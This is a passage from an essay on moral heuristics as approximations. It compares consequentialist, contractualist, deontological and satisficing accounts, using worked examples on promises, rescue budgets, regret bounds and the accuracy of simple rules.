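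A conversation-stopper is a stopping rule, but it needs to sound like a reason, because an arbitrary word wouldn't silence an intelligent colleague. Dennett claims only that having rules works to some extent and having none doesn't work at all. He doesn't claim that the rules behind these phrases are provably the best or always lead to the right answer, and he doesn't think any of them should be permanently beyond question.

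He gives an example from Douglas Hofstadter in which too much reflection does harm. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who didn't press get nothing. It seems obvious that nobody should press, but someone might worry that another person will have doubts, realise that everyone else could have the same worry, and decide to press.

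A tiny doubt about the others doesn't seem enough by itself to justify pressing. If each of the other 19 people independently has a probability p of not pressing, someone who doesn't press can expect 1,000 × p^19 dollars, which is more than $100 as long as p is above about 0.886. With a 1% doubt about each person, the expected payoff is $826, so not pressing is still clearly better. But if people also doubt how others will respond to doubt, p can keep falling until pressing seems sensible. A firm rule such as "don't be the one who spoils it" could prevent this if everyone followed it and expected the others to do so.

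Dennett thinks that people also need defaults to get through an ordinary day. Moral philosophers often ask what someone should do on hearing a drowning man call for help. Dennett considers that question easy, and finds it harder to say how people should choose among the thousand calls for help that reach them every day. Nobody compares them all. People mostly carry on with their current projects until something striking interrupts them, and Dennett doubts that they could defend this practice or do without it.

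Conversation-stoppers are less useful when two of them conflict. "But that would be to break a promise" might end the siblings' discussion in favour of keeping their father at home, while "But he could die there" might end it in favour of moving him. Whichever one they hear last could settle the matter. Some rules may also work only while people don't examine them too closely. Bernard Williams held that a society's ethical institutions shouldn't depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. Dennett replies that this ideal may be out of reach. He may be right, but that isn't a reason to trust any particular rule that would fail if people understood it.

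### Ranking types of action first

If the siblings had already agreed whether safety comes before promises, they could have settled that conflict without relying on who spoke last. Cristani and Burato (2009), in *Approximate solutions of moral dilemmas in multiple agent system*, turn a similar idea into an algorithm. They start from a problem in standard deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about obligations. Suppose a doctor ought to admit P and ought to admit Q, but there is only one bed. Admitting Q means not admitting P, so the logic implies that the doctor ought not to admit P. It also has the rule

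O(A) → ¬O(¬A),

which states that if A is obligatory, not doing A isn't. Together these lead to a contradiction.

Cristani and Burato propose dealing with such dilemmas by ranking actions. They observe that people often have preferences about types of action as well as particular acts, so their method first uses the ranking of types and then makes a second-level choice. In the hospital, the doctors might rank "treat an emergency" first, "respect the waiting list" second, and "use the bed where it will help" third. They would then admit P. If two patients were emergencies, the doctors would need a further comparison to choose between them.

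Comparing types of action instead of individual acts partly answers the objection about combining the parts, because conflicts between types recur more often than whole cases do. It can also save work. Comparing every pair among 100 possible acts takes 4,950 comparisons, but five types take only ten. A hospital could discuss those ten before anyone is waiting for a bed.

Cristani and Burato analyse how much computation their algorithm needs and prove that it is practical to use. But a fast calculation can still start from a bad ranking. Types can also be too broad. Someone who ranks keeping promises above preventing discomfort would have to leave a person in considerable pain to arrive on time for coffee. Narrower types, such as "keep a serious promise", would avoid this, but each new type adds comparisons, and people would have to judge which promises are serious. An act can also belong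 to several types at once. Admitting Q respects the waiting list, uses the bed where it will help and turns away an emergency, so the doctors still have to decide which type to rank it under.

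## What moral heuristics are meant to approximate

The doctors could apply their ranking of duties perfectly and still not know whether it was a good one. To judge it, they would need to know what it was supposed to achieve. The same goes for a single rule such as "keep your promises". Anyone who calls the rule an approximation has to say what the ideal answer is and why the rule usually comes close to it.

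Ross described a case, quoted by Agrawal and Danks, on which the main views differ. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing. The two acts are otherwise equally good. Ross denied that the agent obviously ought to break the promise, and thought that only a much greater difference in value could justify breaking it. If promises matter only because keeping them usually does the most good, the agent should break this one for the extra unit.

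### The best consequences

Many consequentialists think that moral rules stand in for a calculation of which act would do the most good. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level people select moral principles, and at the intuitive level they apply them. An archangel with unlimited powers of thought could work at the critical level all the time. A "prole", Hare's name for someone incapable of critical thinking, should rely entirely on intuition. Human beings fall between the two and need both kinds of thinking, and Hare left the exact mixture to psychology.

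Hare's archangel would break the promise, but Hare can still explain why Ross's verdict feels right. Well-brought-up people have a firm habit of keeping promises. They need it because in real life they hardly ever know the consequences to within one part in a thousand, and they easily persuade themselves that their own case is special. The habit is firm enough to influence them even in an invented case where the figures are certain.

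Other consequentialists, known as rule consequentialists, use rules to define which acts are right. They hold that an act is right if it follows from a right rule, and that a rule is right if things would go better if everyone followed it. A society does better when its members keep their promises, so on this view the agent in Ross's case should keep the promise.

Critics make two standard objections to rule consequentialism. The first is that it amounts to rule worship, because it tells people to follow a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good, which is strange for a theory based on doing good. The second is that it collapses into act consequentialism if its rules include an exception for every such case, because they then recommend exactly the same acts. Hare showed how quickly this happens with a principle that already needed 43 words to say when one may do an act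 of type G to avoid an act of type F.

Agrawal and Danks try to avoid both objections by keeping the act-consequentialist criterion and using rules, which they call maxims, only to decide what to do. A maxim approximates rightness in many situations, and people should override it in circumstances that the theory can describe precisely. An agent with a maxim must first decide whether to think about overriding it and, if she does, whether to override it.

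In their model, following M has a value of 0. Overriding it is equally likely to do 2N units of good or 2N units of harm, and thinking for a time t would tell the agent which. If she thinks first, she will override M only when that does good, so the value of thinking is

½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N.

She should stop to think if N is greater than the value of the time it would take. When the possible gain and loss are tiny, thinking is almost certainly not worth the time, so she should follow the maxim. Suppose a friend asks her where their weapon is, and she would slightly prefer them not to have it. It is unclear whether considering a lie is worth the trouble. If the friend has become ill and seems likely to hurt someone, it clearly is.

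The agent avoids rule worship because she breaks the maxim whenever enough is at stake to justify thinking and thinking favours breaking it. She also avoids collapse, since she needs to think deeply only when she needs to be very confident, so she doesn't calculate in every case and can keep her maxims short. Agrawal and Danks's chess players avoid both faults in a similar way. Novices may cling to their principles, but they soon learn when to break one, and nobody expects them to memorise a principle for every position.

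Deciding whether to think seems to require its own calculation, which would restart the regress that Bales discussed. Agrawal and Danks reply that people only approximate this calculation, perhaps with further heuristics, and cite evidence that people adapt how much they think to the situation. Approximating makes the procedure feasible, but it also makes the conditions for overriding a maxim less precise than they look, and a person's sense of when to stop and think is another heuristic that could be wrong.

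The model also assumes that thinking leads to the truth. Suppose breaking a certain kind of promise does G units of good one time in ten and G units of harm the other nine. Someone who recognises all the good cases but also talks herself into a fifth of the bad ones will, on average, gain 0.1G from the good cases and lose 0.18G from the bad ones. She would do better never to consider breaking such promises, even if thinking took no time. Agrawal and Danks's evidence suggests this is a real danger. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, and players tend to give away a smaller share as the sum grows. They might give $5 out of $10, but $200 out of $500. The model predicts that higher stakes will make people more willing to reconsider a norm of fairness, but in this game players also profit from reconsidering it. Agrawal and Danks don't claim that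 these players are right to keep more.

The same approach might explain where some maxims come from. In Russian roulette, a player has five chances in six of a thrill worth 1 and one chance in six of death, worth −1,000,000,000. Someone who judged the game by imagining ten rounds, with each outcome coming to mind as often as it really happens, would have a 16% chance of never imagining death and agreeing to play. People do better if extreme outcomes come to mind more often than they occur. (Agrawal and Danks say that a single imagined round would then give a 99.99% chance of refusing. But their formula makes thrill and death equally likely to come to mind, so it would take about 13 rounds.)

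A bias like this could give people a strong maxim against acts that are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. Agrawal and Danks use it to explain the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people condemned a fictional brother and sister who slept together once, with contraception and no ill effects, but had trouble saying why. The story removes the risk, but on their account readers would gain too little from reconsidering their maxim to justify the effort.

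Ross's promise is harder for maxim consequentialism to accommodate. In the model, an agent should stick to a maxim because reconsidering it takes effort, but Ross's agent already knows the figures, so she saves no effort by keeping the promise. She should therefore break it to gain one unit of good. If finding the figures would have taken effort equivalent to two units, she should have kept the promise without looking. Maxim consequentialism therefore gives the same verdict as Ross on many everyday promises, but not on the case he described.

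Jan Kulveit extends the idea from single rules to whole theories, suggesting that deontology and virtue ethics are "effective theories" of consequentialism. In physics, an effective theory describes what happens at one scale without including the details at smaller scales. The gas laws, for example, relate pressure to temperature without describing each molecule. Other researchers model moral theories as strategies for agents with limited resources.

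### The agreement people would reach

Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose instead that moral heuristics approximate the agreement people would reach by negotiating. Contractualists hold that morality depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate until they found an arrangement that left each of them better off. This is usually impractical, so people use shortcuts.

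The best agreement needn't be the one that does the most good in total. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving them all to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and has no reason to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains. Here each person gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second, so the product is 50 and the total is only $15.

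People can save effort by imagining a negotiation, reusing the result of an earlier one, or agreeing on something more general than the case at hand. The table applies these shortcuts to the siblings.

| What the agreement covers | Actual negotiation | Imagined negotiation | Earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | They talk through where their father should live | "What would he say if we could ask him?" | "Last time we did it this way" |
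| How much each person's welfare counts | They argue about whose needs come first | "Would she feel that we care enough about her?" | They apply the priorities they already share |
| A rule for many cases | They draw up a rota | "What if everyone did that?" | They follow the rota |

The method at the top left is the most accurate but takes the most effort, while the one at the bottom right is the least accurate and takes the least effort. Levine and colleagues expect people to use the more demanding methods when a situation is unusual or the stakes are high. They also expect people to question a rule when they think renegotiating it would benefit them personally.

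On this view, a promise binds unless both parties agree to drop it, or would agree if they could discuss it. A wouldn't give up 1,000 units for nothing, so the agent should keep the promise even though everyone knows the figures. This matches Ross's verdict, but the same reasoning may require keeping the promise even if B stands to gain a million units, since A has no more reason to agree unless A cares about B or gets something in return. Ross thought a big enough difference would justify breaking the promise. Contractualists could reply that people would settle the rule about promises before knowing whether they would be A or B, and would then allow exceptions for emergencies.

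*When rules are over-ruled*, by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), tested whether people use imagined agreements to decide when to break a rule. In the first study, 360 people read about a man called Hank. A stranger offers him money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue or spilling bleach on the lawn. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead of offering money. Another 100 people said how much money someone would want to accept each kind of damage.

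Participants were more likely to approve when the offer was larger, and less likely when the damage called for more compensation. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither result. But about 60% of participants rejected every request they were asked about.

A utilitarian calculation could also explain why larger offers won more approval, so the researchers asked how much Hank should give his neighbour. Many people said half the money, and others chose amounts that tracked the compensation a neighbour would want. In a second study, Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, whom he couldn't contact. He had also read about Carol, whose house somebody else had painted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42% said he should accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, and another 42% said he should refuse. Nobody wanted him to give it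 to Carol alone, and fewer than 2% wanted him to give it to charity, where it would presumably do more good.

These studies are good evidence that some people consult an imagined agreement when a rule fits a case badly, but much weaker evidence that the rule itself exists to approximate agreements. In the second study, as many people told Hank to refuse as told him to pay only Steve, and the answer of those who said to refuse fits a simple duty to leave other people's property alone. The scenarios were also deliberately fantastical, so that people couldn't fall back on familiar cases. A utilitarian could accept all the results and still think the money should have gone to charity, because the studies don't show how people ought to judge.

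Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, do make a recommendation, though it concerns AI systems. They want a system to choose whichever method m gives the highest value of

E[Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is person i's gain from it compared with not cooperating, Π multiplies these gains together, C measures the resources the method uses, and E is the expected value. A slow method is worth using if it improves the expected agreement by more than it adds to C.

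Subtracting the cost of thinking means the formula needs a common scale for benefits and costs. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the scale used for each person's gains, because doubling all the numbers for one person doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But when a cost is subtracted from those products, the doubling also makes that cost half as important by comparison.

The researchers tested the idea by giving four language models 240 cases. In the 120 hard ones, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. In one type of case, the model had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner whom nobody could reach. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods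 fell in between, and the smallest model seemed to benefit most from this. The researchers wrote the cases and took the negotiated answer as correct, so a high score shows only that a model reached the contractualist answer.

Evidence also partly supports the idea that people trade effort for accuracy. *Resource Rational Moral Judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) found that as the stakes rose, people more often used a more effortful method instead of a general rule. The results for language models were mixed. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that people's choice of method doesn't depend on computational capacity alone. They may prefer certain kinds of judgement, or keep using a stored rule when they could do better.

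A more basic problem is that some people can't bargain. The widower can't negotiate and has nowhere else to go if the talks fail. Nash's solution gives less to people with poor alternatives, so an agreement on terrible pay could count as ideal if the worker had no other options. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people find such arrangements wrong, and that their theory doesn't explain parents' sense of duty to their own children. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds that it has trouble with judgements about animals and people not yet born. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that bargaining power affects people's judgements mainly when bargaining drives the interaction.

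Contractualists can respond by imagining fairer negotiations, for example ones in which nobody knows whether they will be the father or the daughter. The agreement reached this way seems a better target, but it no longer comes from bargaining alone. Someone has to decide who takes part and which facts they may know, and those decisions already involve a view about fairness.

### Duties that stand in for nothing else

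Many deontologists would reject the search for something that moral heuristics approximate. On their view, a daughter who promised to keep her father at home has a reason to do so because she promised. The promise is not evidence of some further fact about welfare or agreement, so there is nothing for it to approximate.

Her case shows the difference because her father has forgotten the promise. Suppose nobody else knows about it, so breaking it wouldn't damage anyone's trust, and that he would be equally happy in either place. If promises matter only for the good they do, she no longer has much reason to keep hers. A deontologist can say she still does, because she gave her word and he never released her from it.

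Deontologists can also point to Ross's view that someone who breaks a promise for a good reason still has a duty to make amends. If a promise were only a rough guide to the right act, it is hard to see why the daughter would owe her father anything once she had found a better guide. Consequentialists can answer that a habit of making amends also does good. That would explain why people should have the habit, but not why the daughter would really owe her father something.

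Deontologists can still use heuristics. "Ask before you assume that someone has released you from a promise" is a useful way to find out whether the promise still binds. "Promises come before favours" could approximate the verdict someone would reach by carefully considering all their duties. In both cases the target is what duty requires, which includes keeping promises.

This view explains less. Ross allowed a large enough benefit to outweigh a promise, but he didn't say how large or why. Agrawal and Danks note a common complaint that deontologists can't explain why one rule matters more in one context and another rule matters more elsewhere. They suggest that people might keep a default ordering of duties and revise it only when the expected benefit of thinking is positive. But to use this suggestion, a deontologist would have to say what counts as a benefit, and might then have to accept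 that moral heuristics approximate a target after all.

### Gigerenzer's moral satisficing

Gigerenzer also doubts that moral rules approximate one ideal, but for a different reason. Outside small, well-defined problems, people rarely know enough to identify the best act, so they can't say how far a rule falls short of it.

*Moral Satisficing* argues that moral behaviour comes mostly from simple social heuristics, such as copying one's peers or leaving a default in place. Whether these heuristics are good or bad depends on the environment in which people use them. Following the default makes someone an organ donor in Austria but not in Germany, so anyone who wants more donors should change the default before trying to change people's values. Similarly, if care home staff tend to copy the previous shift, the manager can improve their behaviour by starting new staff alongside the best carers.

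This is useful advice, but a rule can only fit an environment well or badly with respect to some goal. Copying one's colleagues works as smoothly in a corrupt office as in an honest one. Gigerenzer can reply that groups have several goals, including coordination, speed and decisions they can defend to others, and that people can see a rule failing at one of these without ranking every possible act. That seems right for many rules. It is less helpful when the goals conflict, because improving coordination may make a decision harder to defend, and fit alone doesn't tell people which matters more. (Cass Sunstein and Gigerenzer also disagree about whether moral heuristics commonly misfire.)

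Without an agreed target, people may also start treating a rule's survival as proof that it fits. Stenseke's worry about "optimistic conservatism" applies here to more than Gigerenzer's view, because Hare's well-raised people and the followers of earlier agreements also rely on rules they didn't work out themselves. For example, the siblings may have absorbed a rule that daughters look after elderly parents while sons send money. It may have persisted because few daughters had well-paid jobs to give up, or because nobody asked them. A consequentialist would count how the rule harms daughters now, a contractualist would ask whether they would accept it, and Gigerenzer could ask whether the conditions that once made it workable still exist. Each view therefore lets people criticise an inherited rule, provided they stop to examine it.

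### When the rule and the target come apart

In ordinary cases it makes little difference which view is correct. Levine, Franklin and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party that all the affected neighbours have agreed to and are attending. A police officer who knows this could let the party continue because everyone consents, or because stopping it would do no good. An officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. Derek Parfit thought that consequentialists, contractualists and deontologists agree far more often than they disagree, and compared them to climbers on different sides of the same mountain.

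The disagreements appear when people know that following a rule will miss its supposed target. The table gives variations on Ross's example in which the figures are certain and include every effect. In each, keeping the promise gives A 1,000 units.

| If the agent breaks the promise | Best consequences | Agreement of those affected | Ross's view of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gains 1,001 | Break it | Keep it, since A wouldn't agree | Keep it |
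| B gains 1,000,000 | Break it | Keep it, unless people would have agreed to an exception | Probably break it and make amends |
| B gains 900, and A can't be reached but would happily release the agent for B's sake | Keep it | The agent may break it | Probably keep it, since A hasn't released the agent |

The middle column assumes the agreement is only about this promise, except where it mentions an exception. Gigerenzer has no column because people almost never have figures like these, and he would want to know how promises work in the group involved.

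In the last row, someone who accepts the agreement view can break the promise even though keeping it would do more good, because A would put B first. A consequentialist who cares only about the total has to overrule A's wishes about a promise made for A's benefit. But people can be too quick to assume that someone who can't answer would have said yes, especially when that answer suits them. If A later denied that they would have agreed, the agent could not undo the broken promise by pointing out that the guess had been reasonable.

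The daughter has to make this kind of guess about her father. If her promise was a guide to what would be best for him, his falls may be reason enough to set it aside. If the target is an agreement, she has to ask whether her father, when he asked for the promise, would have released her after three falls. He may have asked for it because he expected her to be tempted to break it. If the promise is a reason in its own right, she may still be justified in moving him, but she should treat this as breaking her word and try to make it up to him, perhaps by bringing him back to the house on Sundays while he is well enough.

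## When an approximation is good enough

People who agree on what a moral rule should approximate can still disagree about how close it has to come. The siblings can't put numbers on most of what matters to them, so a case with clear numbers is an easier place to start. A relief agency has a rescue budget of 10 units. One project costs 1 unit and would save 2 people, and another costs 10 units and would save 10. Every life counts equally, and the projects don't affect each other.

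### Ratio and regret

Two measures of error are in common use. If a is the agency's plan, a* is the best plan and V is the number of people a plan saves, then

ratio = V(a) / V(a*) and regret = V(a*) − V(a).

Suppose the agency funds projects in order, starting with the one that saves the most people per unit of money, and stops when it can't afford the next one. It funds the small project, which leaves 9 units, too few for the large one. This plan saves 2 people when the agency could have saved 10, so its ratio is 0.2 and its regret is 8. The agency can repair the method as the siblings did for their shopping, by comparing this plan with the best single project and choosing whichever saves more people. It then funds the large project and saves 10. As before, the repaired method always saves at least half as many people as the best possible plan if the budget would cover each project by itself.

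With some lists, it saves barely more than half as many people as the best choice would. Suppose one project costs 5.1 units and saves 52 people, while two others cost 5 units each and save 50 each. The first saves slightly more people per unit, so the agency funds it and can't afford either of the others. The first is also the best single project, so the repair changes nothing. The agency saves 52 people when it could have saved 100 by funding the other two, which gives a ratio of 0.52 and a regret of 48.

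The ratio depends on whether people count lives saved or deaths. If 12 people are in danger and the best plan saves 10 while another saves 5, the second plan saves half as many people but leads to three and a half times as many deaths (7 instead of 2). The regret is 5 lives by either count. However, the regret from saving 5 fewer people is the same whether the best plan would have saved 10 people or 10,000.

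An agency that doesn't know the best plan can't calculate either figure, but it can still put bounds on both. The repaired rule guarantees at least half the best result, so if its plan saves 60 people, no plan can save more than 120, and the regret is at most 60. The agency can often get a tighter bound from its own list of projects. Suppose it has funded projects in order of people saved per unit, saved 95 people and has 1 unit left, and the next project would save 8 people per unit. No later project saves more per unit, so no plan can save more than 103 people, and the regret is at most 8. The agency's plan is therefore at least 92% as good as the best, well above the guaranteed half.

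### Whether half the lives can be enough

The figure of one half comes from a proof about one method. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim showed in 1975 that slower methods for this kind of problem can guarantee 90%, 99% or any other share below 100%. An agency therefore needs a reason to choose a method that guarantees only half.

Stenseke holds that someone has to justify any threshold for permissible acts, and writes that trade-offs between the best answer and a feasible one may need a normative justification too. This seems right. Even if the agency can prove that it will save at least half as many people as the best plan would, whether that is acceptable is a moral question.

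Whether an approximation is good enough may depend on how hard it would have been to find a better plan. With three projects on the list, anyone could have spent a minute or two and found the plan that saves 100 people. The families of the people who died could reasonably ask why nobody did, and it wouldn't be enough to tell them that the method always does at least half as well as the best plan. With ten thousand projects and an hour before the water rises, the same result might be the best anyone could expect.

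People may also object to how the agency chose, even if its regret is zero. Ranking projects by lives per unit tends to favour places that are cheap to reach, so if the agency uses this ranking every year, the same remote villages may keep losing out. A consequentialist who counts only lives could accept that, but someone who thinks each village deserves a fair chance of rescue could not, and neither ratio nor regret measures this kind of fairness.

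An approximation guarantee covers only the quantity in the proof, which isn't always the one that matters morally. Stenseke cites a quick method for getting within one half of an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Payoffs in that result run from 0 to 1, and "within one half" means that no player could gain more than one half by switching. Two hospitals sharing ambulances could meet this standard and still save far fewer than half the patients they could have saved.

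### Bounded Morality

The rescue budget leaves out the difficulty of predicting what a plan will do, but *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) includes it. The paper represents a moral problem as a network in which each point is a person or other being that matters, and each link shows that one directly affects another. The network's value at any moment is the sum of terms for its points and linked pairs. An act's value is the total of these values over all future moments, with later moments counting for less.

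Nobody can follow the whole network for ever, so an agent simplifies in two ways. Breadth, b, is the number of points and links the agent keeps separate. An agent who groups several people into one point has to treat them all alike. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead the agent looks. In a simple version of the model, the cost of thinking is

αb + βbHᵖ,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. Since the total can't exceed the agent's budget, anyone who wants to consider more people separately can't look as far ahead. Regret is the true long-run value of the best act minus that of the act the agent chooses. Kanwal and colleagues count it as moral progress when people lower their average regret without a larger budget.

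In their example, a platform wants to reduce polarisation among five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two groups. Sanctioning a user immediately makes them less polarised but also resentful, and the resentment then makes them more polarised. The table shows the value of three policies. All the values are negative because the model counts only harms, so the best policy is the one with the value closest to zero.

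| Steps counted | No sanctions | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| All | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner who counts two steps sanctions both the extremists and the connector, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. A planner who counts ten steps also foresees that the connector's resentment would spread through the network, and so sanctions only the extremists. This policy is better in the long run, and the two-step planner's regret is about 0.32.

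A planner who looked six steps ahead instead of two would do three times the work and make the same mistake, because with the same numbers the wider sanction stays ahead for the first six steps and falls behind only at the seventh. In other problems, extra depth adds little at any point. Stenseke describes simulations of rock-paper-scissors and of negotiation in which players gained no notable advantage from reasoning more than two levels deep about what the other player was thinking.

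Grouping can be as harmful as looking too few steps ahead. If the planner puts the extremists and the connector in one group, it can't sanction only the extremists, and the regret is again about 0.32 however far ahead it looks. But the regret is zero if the planner groups the two extremists together, groups the two moderates together, and keeps the connector separate. This grouping also reduces the computation needed. If α, β and p are all 1, and links inside a group don't count, looking seven steps ahead takes 88 units of computation with five separate users and 40 with these three groups. The grouping works because it only puts together people whom the best policy treats alike, so the planner has to know something about the best policy to choose it.

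Kanwal and colleagues also use breadth and depth to describe moral theories as strategies for agents with limited resources, and they call these descriptions caricatures. Utilitarians consider many people and simply add up the effects, which works well when those people have little influence on one another. Deontologists save effort by ruling out some acts before comparing the rest, though with enough people and rules, they may rule out every act. Contractualists look deeply into the objections of a few parties. Someone with a virtuous character acts at once on dispositions learned earlier, and care ethics concentrates on the close relationships around one person. On this account, people who share values may disagree because they spend their limited effort differently.

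This could explain some disagreements, but the model isn't neutral between the theories. It measures regret against a discounted total of welfare, which is also what its utilitarian tries to maximise. If a daughter keeps a promise and everyone is somewhat worse off as a result, the model counts her choice as an error. A deontologist would say that she did what she ought to do and that the model measures the wrong thing.

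To isolate the effects of breadth and depth, Kanwal and colleagues also explicitly assume that the planner knows the welfare function, knows how the network will change and finds the best policy within any simplification. In practice the welfare function may be the hardest part to get right. Theirs counts disagreement between linked users as a harm, but gives no weight to the injustice of punishing a connector who may have broken no rules. If that injustice counted for more than 0.209, even the two-step planner would have left the connector alone. A moderator who looked no steps ahead and followed the rule "don't punish people who have done nothing wrong" would also have left the connector alone.

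### How errors combine

Someone who divides a problem makes several approximate judgements, and the errors combine in different ways depending on how the answers fit together. Suppose the siblings answer five different questions, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five answers are right is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If they instead ask five people the same question and go with the majority, they need only three right answers. The chance of getting at least three is

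10(0.9³)(0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.99.

The 59% figure is lower than the siblings' chance of making the right decision, because a wrong answer to one part may not change the outcome. If they overestimate the risk of a fall in the house, but would have chosen the care home anyway, the mistake does no harm. The siblings can change each answer in turn to see whether the decision changes, then spend their time on the ones that affect it.

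The 99% figure is more fragile because it assumes that the five people make mistakes independently. Suppose each person is still right 90% of the time overall, but there is an 8% chance that all five have read the same mistaken medical report and get the answer wrong. If their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right only about 92% of the time. Voting can even make things worse when each person is usually wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. This is a serious worry in ethics, since people who grew up with the same prejudice may all make the same mistake and treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

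Numerical estimates behave similarly. If the siblings add up five costs, and each estimate is typically out by £10 in a random direction, the total is typically out by about £22, because some of the errors cancel. But if every estimate is £10 too low, the total is £50 too low.

When the values of the parts add together, there is also a limit on the regret from dividing the problem. Suppose the siblings come within e₁ of the best answer on the first part, e₂ on the second, and so on. If the parts also interact, and the interactions always add between L and H to the total, then

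regret ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + (H − L).

If the answers don't compete for a shared budget and the parts don't interact, getting at least half the possible value from each part guarantees at least half overall. But when the result depends on every part working together, the fractions multiply. Suppose a vaccination programme needs supplies, transport, cold storage, staff and willing patients, and a shortfall in each halves the number of people it can reach. The programme then reaches only about 3% of the people it could have reached.

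### Evidence on simple rules

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) reviewed evidence that simple rules often aren't much less accurate than complex ones, so these errors aren't always a strong reason to avoid them. He compared several ways of combining the same information into a prediction, including human judgement, regression (a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past cases), equal weights for every factor, and random weights. For the last two, people chose only which factors to include and whether each counted for or against. The table shows how closely the predictions matched the results, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

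| What people predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

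Equal weights and even random weights beat the human judges in every row. People helped by choosing the factors but lost accuracy when they combined them in their heads. Equal weights also beat regression at predicting grades and ratings, but clearly lost to it in the first row, where data from 861 patients were available to estimate the right weights.

Dawes also described a decision about values in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet and opponents thought it would cause terrible injuries. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues asked ballistics experts to rate different bullets for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. Since the two sides disagreed about the weights, the researchers weighted the three equally. The city adopted a bullet that stopped people more effectively than its existing one and was less likely to injure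 them severely. This is encouraging, but a bullet that does better on both counts is an improvement whatever the weights. The case doesn't show that equal weights would have been right if more stopping power had meant worse injuries.

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) explains why ignoring information can improve predictions. It discusses tests on 20 data sets, in which each method had to predict which of two things scored higher, such as which of two schools had more dropouts. The methods learned from half of the data and were scored on the percentage of correct predictions they made about the other half. Guessing would score 50%.

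| Method | Cues used, on average | Right on the data it learned from | Right on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best and predicted the new ones worst. Statisticians explain this by dividing prediction error into parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error a method would make on average over many samples, variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is what no method can predict. A simple rule often has more bias because it can't represent a complicated pattern, but it also has less variance because it has fewer weights to fit to chance patterns in a small sample. With little data, the lower variance can outweigh the added bias.

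The differences are only a few percentage points, and they are measured against ordinary regression. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) built a range of models running from regression to heuristics such as take-the-best. Models in between, which kept all the information but relied on it cautiously, did best in all of their simulations. So these results support using simple rules when people would otherwise fit a complicated one badly, but they don't show that throwing information away is best.

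These tests also don't show that simple rules give good moral verdicts, because, like the estimation experiments, they had answers that researchers could check. The tests support using equal weights to predict how well the father will settle in each home, but not to weigh his safety against the daughter's promise.

### Conditions for relying on a heuristic

The ratio and the regret both compare a quick answer with the best one, but finding the best one also has a cost. Let q be the chance that the quick answer is wrong, L the average loss when it is wrong, and D the loss from taking the time to find the best answer. If a slower method would find it, relying on the heuristic does better on average when

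qL < D.

Anything that lowers q or L, or raises D, strengthens the case for the heuristic. This gives six conditions to look for. None is necessary, since a very harmful delay can justify a rough rule even when the other conditions aren't met.

Weak interaction between the parts lowers both q and L. In the inequality for divided problems, where L instead means the lowest interaction, weak interaction makes H − L small, so good answers to the parts add up to a nearly best answer to the whole. The agency whose measures saved the same people twice did not meet the condition of weak interaction.

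If the good options are about equally good, it matters little which one people choose. Suppose two care homes are worth 80 and 78 to the father. Tossing a coin between them has an expected regret of 1, and another month of visits could easily leave him worse off by more than that. Sometimes accepting slightly less than the best even improves the result. Stenseke mentions a 1986 finding by Roy Radner that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate for longer if they are content with a payoff close to the best.

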